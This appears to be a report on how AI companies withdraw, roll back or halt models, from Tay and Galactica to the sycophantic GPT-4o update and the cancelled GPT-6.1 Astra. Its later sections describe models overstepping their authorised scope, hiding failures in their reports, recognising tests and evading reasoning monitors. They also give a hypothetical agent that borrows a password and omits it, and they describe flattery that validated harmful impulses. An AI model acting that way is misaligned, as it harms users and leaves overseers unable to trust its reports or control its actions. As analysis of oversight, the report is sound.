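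LeCun's and Pineau's reasons could both be true. Taylor, who was better placed to know than either of them, told Lambert that he wasn't sure he was allowed to discuss the decision and that the "true reasons" would astonish people. So the public account is probably incomplete, and LeCun's claim that the team acted alone is uncertain too.

Galactica remained available after Meta closed the demo. Taylor and colleagues had released the model openly along with their paper, and Meta said in its statement that researchers could still get it. Lambert remarked years later that people could still run it themselves. Meta could not have recalled those copies, just as OpenAI could not recall GPT-2. The takedown did keep out casual users, though. The largest version had 120 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 240 gigabytes, three times the memory of the biggest AI chips in common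 use in 2022. A research group could run a model that size, but most people who wanted a fake abstract for a joke could not.

### The two takedowns compared

| | Tay | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Twitter users and journalists, within hours | Scientists and journalists, within two days |
| Authority | Microsoft | Meta; according to LeCun, the project team |
| Lever | Disconnecting the chatbot from its accounts | Closing the demo website |
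| What outsiders could still use | Nothing | The weights and code |
| Who depended on it | Almost nobody | Almost nobody |

The public noticed the faults in both Tay and Galactica. The companies' own tests had missed them or had not been designed to look for them. Each company could then easily shut its system down, because it ran the service on its own computers and the service had no paying customers who would complain.

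Galactica came closer than Tay to having users who relied on it. Taylor told Lambert that his team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where many scientists write their papers, to add the model to the site as a writing assistant. If that had happened before the criticism began, taking Galactica down would have interrupted people's work, and Meta might have chosen to fix the citations while keeping the service running.

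### Why did ChatGPT stay up?

The obvious explanation for both takedowns is that the output was too harmful to continue. This is convincing for Tay, because it was posting hatred in public, sometimes to people who had done nothing to provoke it, and Microsoft had no quick fix.

Harm is a much weaker explanation for Galactica's withdrawal. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta closed the Galactica demo, and left it running even though it also produced false statements in a confident tone. LeCun and Pineau both maintained that Galactica had made up less than ChatGPT, but they worked for Meta and gave no figures, so their comparison proves little. Even if ChatGPT was several times more accurate, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and must have produced far more false statements in total than Galactica did in three days. The amount of false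 text therefore can't explain why Galactica was withdrawn and ChatGPT wasn't. Harm could still explain it if ChatGPT's benefits outweighed the harm it did, or if errors do more damage when they look like published science.

*Framing* is another possible explanation. Meta had promised a tool that could write scientific articles, and Pineau thought the gap between people's expectations and what the research could do was too big. OpenAI presented a general chatbot and said plainly in its announcement that the answers could be wrong. But according to Taylor, the Galactica demo also carried four disclaimers about hallucination. Both companies had warned their users, so if framing mattered, it was because of what Meta said Galactica was for.

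Galactica and ChatGPT also had different audiences. Galactica went first to scientists, who check references as part of their work and whose names were appearing on papers they had not written. ChatGPT's users mostly asked for text such as poems and emails, where an invented fact matters less or goes unnoticed. The Decoder noted that experts were fairly unenthusiastic about ChatGPT too, but they were only a small part of its audience.

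Meta's staff have mainly blamed the company's reputation. LeCun complained of "anti-Meta prejudice", and Taylor said that people still associated the company with the 2016 US election. Nolan's *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'* quotes LeCun as saying that people are impressed by such a tool if it "doesn't come from a big tech company". This theory is convenient for Meta and may be partly right, but it doesn't explain everything. BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that sometimes produced offensive remarks and conspiracy theories, was also heavily criticised in the press that summer. Fortune (2023) describes that criticism but mentions a takedown only for Galactica.

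Early popularity helps explain why OpenAI kept ChatGPT running for months, since each new user made it harder to withdraw. It explains the first few days less well. Galactica was also heavily used, and ChatGPT could reach 100 million users only because OpenAI had not closed it in the first week.

What each company stood to lose may have mattered more than any of these. Taylor told Lambert that language models were not a priority at Meta, and contrasted his team of seven or eight with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI, whose whole business was language models. LeCun said in Futurism's *It's nothing revolutionary* that Google and Meta had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up". Meta would have gained little by keeping an embarrassing demo open, and a few exhausted researchers were taking most of the abuse. If OpenAI had withdrawn its model, it would have given up its most promising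 product.

The evidence doesn't separate these explanations well. Galactica and ChatGPT differed in purpose, audience, owner, popularity and training, since OpenAI had refined ChatGPT with human feedback. Taylor doubted that a better model would have saved Galactica, but nobody tested that by releasing the same model under another company's name.

Meta seems to have concluded that it had given too many people access to Galactica. When it released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. LeCun explained the restriction by saying that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face". A week after the release, somebody posted a download link for Llama's weights on 4chan.

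## How are live models and features rolled back?

Microsoft switched off Tay, and Meta switched off the Galactica demo. A company that hosts a model can usually try something milder first, such as rewriting the model's instructions or restoring an earlier version.

### From new instructions to full shutdown

The table lists the main levers over a hosted system, roughly from mildest to strongest.

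| Lever | What the developer does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Edits the *system prompt*, text that the model receives before every conversation | The weights stay the same, so the fault can resurface |
| Filters | Blocks certain inputs or outputs, such as code that looks like malware | A program has to be able to recognise the fault |
| Usage limits | Caps the number of users, or how many prompts they can send per hour | Harm slows down but continues |
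| Removing a function | Switches off one ability, such as making images or browsing the web | Helps only if the fault is confined to that function |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Full shutdown | Takes the model away from everyone | Everyone who relies on the model loses it |

The order is only approximate, since a very low usage limit can hurt customers more than losing a function they rarely use. Developers can also combine levers or apply them to some users only. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an invented example in which a company raises its hourly prompt limit, making it practical to run automated agents on its model. Journalists then discover that agents built on the model are helping to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already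 approved, such as emergency services.

Shutdowns also vary in degree. A developer can take a model off the market, cut the power to its servers, delete the model, or promise not to relaunch it until outsiders have reviewed it. Microsoft never relaunched Tay, whereas Anthropic's 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 was a suspension.

### Planning for a rollback in advance

O'Brien and his colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted developers to prepare for catastrophic cases, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen. They adapted a four-stage process from cybersecurity, which applies only to models whose developer still controls access.

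In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, decides what evidence should trigger which response, and writes down who may order it. During monitoring, the second stage, staff keep testing the model after release, watch how people use it, read user reports and the news, and separate real incidents from false alarms. In the third stage, execution, the developer alerts the authorities, contains the damage, and starts to repair the cause. In the pathogen case, for example, closing the user's account might contain the damage, but repairing the cause would mean retraining the model so that it no longer helps anyone with such a design. In the last stage, recovery, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outside help, decides whether to restore service, considers refunds, and investigates why nobody caught the problem earlier.

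Another of their invented cases shows why the plan has to specify who can decide to shut a model down. One night, a model with internet access starts hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself, to use their computing power for a task. Customers get answers unrelated to their questions. Once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 am the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system, but the chief executive is asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission.

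O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks in advance with customers that rely on a model for essential work, especially where an interruption could endanger people. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They suggest writing these arrangements into contracts, along with the developer's right to restrict the model, so that a customer cannot easily sue the developer for doing so. They add that for some purposes, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer not to use AI than to rely on a fallback.

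Even a well-prepared company may hesitate to take a model offline, because its customers may move to a less cautious competitor during the outage. Almost nobody depended on Tay or Galactica, but O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use.

Their plan also depends on someone anticipating the fault, since a trigger has to measure something. They admit that harms which build up gradually may never register as incidents. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made its model flatter users.

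### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's update made it *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with and praised people too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them.

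The problem arose in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

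Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.2. Changing the weights to 60/40 leaves it narrowly ahead, at 6.8 to 6.6, so the change looks harmless. A second change of the same size, to 50/50, puts the flattering answer ahead by 7.0 to 6.5. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither change would have done so alone.

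### Why OpenAI launched the update anyway

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation, along with safety tests. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still had the old one.

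The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process.

The A/B test looked good too, because users liked the new version. That was weak evidence, since OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to get good ratings. Users who enjoyed the flattery would have improved the results. A short trial was also unlikely to show whether users would still welcome the praise after acting on it for weeks.

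Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against its metrics and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that reported a sharper disagreement, based on more than 40 interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. By that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's post-mortem describes the result more favourably, saying that users liked the model. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the A/B tests measured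 usage patterns among other things.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days watching how people used the model and reading their complaints. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started restoring the previous version of the ChatGPT model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first, and that Altman promised it to paying users later on Tuesday.

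This was quick for a service of that size, and it shows why it helps to use new instructions and a rollback together. New instructions could reach users overnight, but undoing the training required the rollback, which took another day.

However, the earlier version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that Altman and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt uniquely understood by it. The April update cannot have caused those conversations, so removing it could not have fully solved the problem.

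### What became launch-blocking

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised better training, more testing by users and a choice of personalities, but did not mention that expert testers had had doubts. The programmer Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published on 2 May, which reminded him of a good engineering report on an outage.

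According to the second post-mortem, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests had mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. It said it would now treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block one. It was also adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and promised to act on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It would let volunteers try some updates early.

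These promises address what went wrong, but leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI did not say what score a model had to reach on sycophancy, or how many testers had to be uneasy before a launch would be stopped. A manager who wanted to release an update could still decide that the testers' doubts were too vague.

### Switching off one function: Gemini and Apple

Google and Apple each had a fault confined to one function, so they could remove that function and leave the rest of the product running.

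In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it made historically inaccurate pictures by including people of various races. MobileSyrup gives the examples of Nazi-era German soldiers and the US Founding Fathers. Critics, including Elon Musk, accused Google of being "woke". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the tool.

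Google's senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for a picture of football players would not always produce players of the same ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Google turned off images of people and left the rest of Gemini running.

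Apple's fault affected other companies more directly. iPhones used AI to condense several notifications into one short summary. In December 2024 a summary of BBC headlines falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The false headline appeared to come from the BBC's own app. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* says the broadcaster complained that month but heard nothing until January, when Apple offered to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Press groups said this was not enough, and after further errors Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

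| | Gemini's images of people | Apple's news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Historically false images, and public criticism | False headlines, and complaints from news organisations |
| Suspension | February 2024, about three weeks after launch | Mid-January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint |
| What stayed on | The chatbot and its other images | Summaries for other kinds of app, now in italics |
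| Return | From late August 2024 | In a test version in July 2025, then in the finished iOS 26 |

Apple probably took longer than Google partly because the BBC bore much of the damage. Google's faulty images carried its own name, but Apple's errors appeared beside the logos of news organisations, which could complain but had no way to turn the summaries off.

Apple also had a slower way to roll back its summaries, through a software update. Willison (2024) understood that a small model on the phone wrote them, so Apple could not simply make the change on a server. It removed the function in iOS 18.3, which went first to beta testers. Anyone who had not installed the update could presumably still get false headlines. But Apple was in a better position than the publisher of an open-weight model, because it controls the software around the model and most owners eventually update their phones.

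Both features were unavailable for about six months. Google began letting some paying customers generate images of people again in late August 2024. Apple restored its news summaries on 22 July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Apple now made users choose whether to receive summaries for news, and labelled each one as AI-generated.

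Apple said it had improved the summaries but added a red warning that they might change a headline's meaning, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reported. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* found that the new summaries ranged from funny to confusing. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders had asked Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. No language model could have met that standard, and Apple instead asked users to accept the risk. That seems fair to iPhone owners, who can decline, but the BBC still cannot opt out of having its headlines rewritten for those who accept.

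### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

Few people depended on Gemini's pictures or Apple's summaries, but GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the menu. Although this was an ordinary retirement rather than a stop decision, it showed how much resistance a stop decision might meet.

Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Altman wrote, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" while deciding how long to keep older models. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some customers were cancelling. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended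 on for their work had been a mistake. Within about a week, GPT-4o was back in the model menu by default for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

OpenAI had a safety reason to want people to stop using GPT-4o. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had said GPT-5 produced less unhealthy emotional reliance. In September the company tried a milder measure, allowing ChatGPT to switch to another model partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This annoyed many of the people who had fought to keep the model, because they had often wanted it for those conversations. In November the OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned"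 and hoped it would die soon.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed. The figure makes the remaining group sound smaller than it was. Even if ChatGPT had only the 500 million users it had the previous spring, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. And if OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, lowered the percentage.

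This time, OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o until 3 April in their custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. O'Brien and colleagues had asked for much the same thing for customers with critical systems. Somebody who relied on GPT-4o to get through a depression had a stronger claim to continued access than many businesses, but got only the two weeks' notice.

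### What researchers measured

Several studies have counted what people posted about losing GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all of them from X. Naito classed 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as expressions of emotional attachment, such as calling the model a friend or partner. He attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves, but the samples were small (74 posts in one language and 76 in the other), so it could also reflect who happened to be posting.

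In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Lai found a much lower rate of attachment than Naito found in English posts, probably in part because the two researchers searched for different posts and defined their categories differently.

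Lai also looked at why the complaints had turned into a campaign. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, such as a right to choose one's own tools. Among posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice, the share was about 15%. With only 31 posts in the first group, the exact figure means little, but the difference fits what happened next. OpenAI gave people back the choice, which calmed the August protest even though GPT-5 remained the default.

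Wu collected 61,846 posts from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of a real substitute. A post could count under two headings. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative.

Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, not in August, even though OpenAI had given notice and spent months improving the replacements. Notice does not seem to have reduced the protest, and it may have given people time to organise. But most users had left GPT-4o by then, and those who remained were probably the most attached.

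All three studies sampled people who were upset enough to post. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The studies show the protesters' reasons, but not how many users felt the same way or how they were a month later. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found in Reddit discussions that people reacted very differently to similar changes. Some grieved, some looked for a technical fix and others drifted away. Still, the protesters did not have to be typical to succeed, since OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because of feedback from "a subset" of its paying users.

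Researchers draw different lessons from this attachment. Lai argues that companies building companion-like products should plan how to retire them, for example by letting people keep an archive or use the old model for a while. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because tuning a model for emotional closeness can lead users to fight its removal. The GPT-4o case gives some support to this worry, since the warmth people campaigned to keep was not easy to separate from the eagerness to please that OpenAI had tried to reduce.

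Naito recommends gradual changes and short periods when both the old and new models are available, though he acknowledges that keeping an older model with known weaknesses can put users at risk. An overlap of a few weeks makes sense for a planned retirement, but it would have been a bad way to handle the April 2025 update, because the people who most enjoyed the flattery would have been the most likely to keep using the faulty version.

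## What stopped products and models just before launch?

OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o within about a day, but the flattering version had already reached a great many people. A company that stops before launch doesn't expose its users to the fault or have to take anything away from them. But it has to find the fault without their help, often after announcing a launch date.

Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI have all stopped products or models just before launch since 2024. Their reasons ranged from a database that malware could read to a model that misreported its own work.

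### Recall: outsiders found the flaw first

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of a new line of Windows laptops. Recall would take a screenshot every few seconds, and software on the laptop would read its text so that owners could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to launch it with the laptops on 18 June.

Recall kept its records on the laptop and sent nothing to Microsoft, which the company presented as a strong protection. But enthusiasts got an early copy running on ordinary hardware, and security researchers who inspected it before the launch found that Recall stored the text in a plain database. Windows encrypts the disk, which helps protect a stolen laptop that is switched off, but once the owner has logged in, malware could read the database. Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist, published a small tool called TotalRecall that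 copied and searched the records. A thief could use such access to collect every bank statement the victim had looked at in recent weeks, instead of waiting for the victim to open one.

On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the owner turned it on, and would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open it. On 13 June it postponed the launch. Its president, Brad Smith, was answering questions in Congress that day about the company's earlier security failures, so it is hard to say how much the decision was due to the researchers and how much to the hearing. The laptops went on sale without Recall. Microsoft rebuilt the storage so that the records stayed encrypted until the owner signed in. It began testing with volunteers in November and released Recall in April 2025, about ten months late.

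The researchers could do this because Recall ran on a laptop, where anyone with a copy could examine it. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased hosted model that way unless the developer gives them access.

The redesign made the records much harder to steal. It did less for people who send private messages to a Recall user and have no say in whether the laptop keeps them. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from taking screenshots of its Windows app by default.

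### Siri: features that did not work reliably

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of its assistant Siri that could search a person's emails and messages and act inside apps, for example to work out when a parent's flight would land. It advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16 that autumn. On 7 March 2025 it postponed them to the following year, saying they would take longer than it had thought.

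Bloomberg reported soon afterwards that a senior Siri manager had told staff the features failed up to a third of the time. An error such as a wrong flight time is worse than a badly written poem, because the user may act on it without checking.

Recall worked as Microsoft had designed it, but the design was unsafe. Apple's software didn't work reliably enough, though its design may have been fine. Reliability is much easier to test than the safety of a design, because a team can write a thousand requests and count how many succeed. Finding the security flaw in Recall took someone who thought like an attacker.

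The postponement still hurt Apple, even though nobody had used the new Siri. Apple withdrew a television advertisement that showed it, and customers sued, arguing that they had bought phones for features that did not exist. If Apple had waited to advertise until the features worked, few people would have noticed the delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview: too good at finding flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

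Anthropic instead offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

The argument for giving defenders a head start is that attackers can move faster. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a week and software maintainers can repair 50 a week. The repairs would take 20 weeks, and if everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could find and exploit the remaining flaws during that time. The real backlog looked worse at the start. Anthropic said at the launch that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

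According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), access to the model widened in June to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Before that, members of a Discord group had got in by guessing the model's web address, with help from a contractor's access. The breach was embarrassing because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell. But Anthropic could shut the group out again because it hosted the model itself.

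Sceptics complained, as they had about GPT-2, that a company advertises a model by calling it dangerous. The security firm AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when given the relevant code. The skill was therefore less exclusive than Anthropic had suggested, but the small models may not have been able to do the same job, because the hard part is searching millions of lines of code without knowing where the flaw is.

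OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement five months later, when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after an earlier delay. The public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration attack. The full version went first to a small group that included the US government and companies OpenAI had already vetted. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* reports OpenAI's claim that the model reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level in the company's rules.

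So by September at the latest, a second company had a model with dangerous hacking skills. Shevlane estimated that the staged release of GPT-2 gained four to seven months, and Anthropic's decision may have gained about as much. But this time OpenAI also restricted its version, so defenders kept their head start after Anthropic lost its lead.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that overstepped and misreported

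On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two faults to the press, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

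According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. That strength was probably related to the model's faults. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

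In a hypothetical case, a manager asks an AI agent to update a sales spreadsheet, but the agent lacks permission to open the file. Developers reward persistence because an agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use. A very persistent agent, though, might find a colleague's saved password and use it to get in, which exceeds its scope because the manager never allowed it to borrow passwords. If the agent then reports only that the spreadsheet is up to date, the manager has no reason to look into how it was updated. This omission hides the unauthorized access, so the two faults together are much worse than either alone.

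GPT-6 Astra had done extremely well on a test of whether a model stays within the target it has permission to work on when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI had built the test after an incident in which its agents acted against the download site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes the model as better at respecting security boundaries.

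Less than four weeks after releasing that model, OpenAI cancelled its successor, partly for overstepping. The extra training for persistence may have undone earlier gains, or the perfect score may have made GPT-6 Astra look safer than it was. A model that oversteps 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 trials without overstepping. The test was also modelled on one particular incident, and a model can learn not to overstep in that situation and still do so in others. Either way, OpenAI could not assume that a new version would behave as well as its predecessor, even when the version number rose by only 0.1.

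### Did OpenAI scrap the model or delay it?

From the first day, the *Wall Street Journal* and Ray described a cancellation, while Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, described a delay.

Ray reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" is compatible with either a cancellation or a delay, since a company can keep working on a model that narrowly fails. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place, which supports the view that it cancelled GPT-6.1. Customers waiting for a better Astra still waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. GPT-6.2 may also contain much of the same work, in which case "delayed" isn't far wrong as a description of the project.

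OpenAI also kept the version number, using it for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It published Terra's safety results on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. The tests covered, among other things, whether Terra respected warnings and avoided deceiving users, so OpenAI was at least checking for the kind of fault that had stopped Astra.

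The warning came from OpenAI's own researchers, according to Beaumont. Jain explained the decision in public, but someone else may have made it. It would matter whether the safety staff could block the launch themselves or had to persuade an executive who also wanted a new product in October.

The timing gave OpenAI other reasons to look cautious. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, and the industry was under pressure over how people might abuse its models. But a newspaper broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen when the news came out. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could also have made a smaller sacrifice than giving up a new model a few days before the month it was due to launch.

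### What outside experts said

Three academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but wanted more than the company had offered.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. He also warned that if developers train a model to do better on the tests where the fault appeared, it may learn to pass those tests but keep the underlying behaviour. He wanted evidence that any improvement held in situations the tests had not covered. That is a reasonable demand, given that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score and its successor failed so soon afterwards.

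Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little too simple, because engineers have agreed ways to test brakes, but no one has yet agreed how often an AI agent may overstep before it counts as defective. Baronchelli's research also suggests that testing agents one at a time doesn't always show how a group will behave, because the size of the group can change the result. As people put agents to work in large teams, one agent's disregard for a boundary could spread to the others and become harder to notice. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to do harm.

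Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more concerned with who makes the rules than with slowing development. He argued that governments should set enforceable limits, and complained that less changes as companies talk more about slowing down.

### What had OpenAI fixed in GPT-6.2 Astra?

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Its opening summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developers intend), particularly those that involve working as an agent, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the summary point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

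The first result suggests that OpenAI had brought overstepping back to roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra. The second is awkward, because one of the two reasons for stopping GPT-6.1 was that it was not honest enough about its own work. The system card has a separate page on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report from the technology site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline gives no baseline, but the system card's comparison suggests it is GPT-6 Astra.

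OpenAI released a model that was less honest about its failures than the one customers already had. The new model may still have been a big improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, but comparing it with GPT-6 Astra can't show that.

Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, and argues that similar scores on newer models mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less trustworthy as models get more capable. Two other findings in the system card partly support him. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test. We can't tell from the scores whether GPT-6.2 does this, but they are weaker evidence about its alignment than the same scores would have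 been for an older model.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gathers feedback from early users, most of it negative, and describes "mission creep", in which the model takes on more than the user wanted, as common. This is one blogger's reading of other people's comments, and annoyed users post more than contented ones. Altman praised the models' abilities but conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make them "nice to work with".

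### Anthropic's pause on general releases

OpenAI stopped one model because of how it behaved. Anthropic announced a broader stop on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would not release any new frontier model to the general public until its misuse filters had improved. These filters check users' requests and the model's output, and block such things as help with an attack on a computer network.

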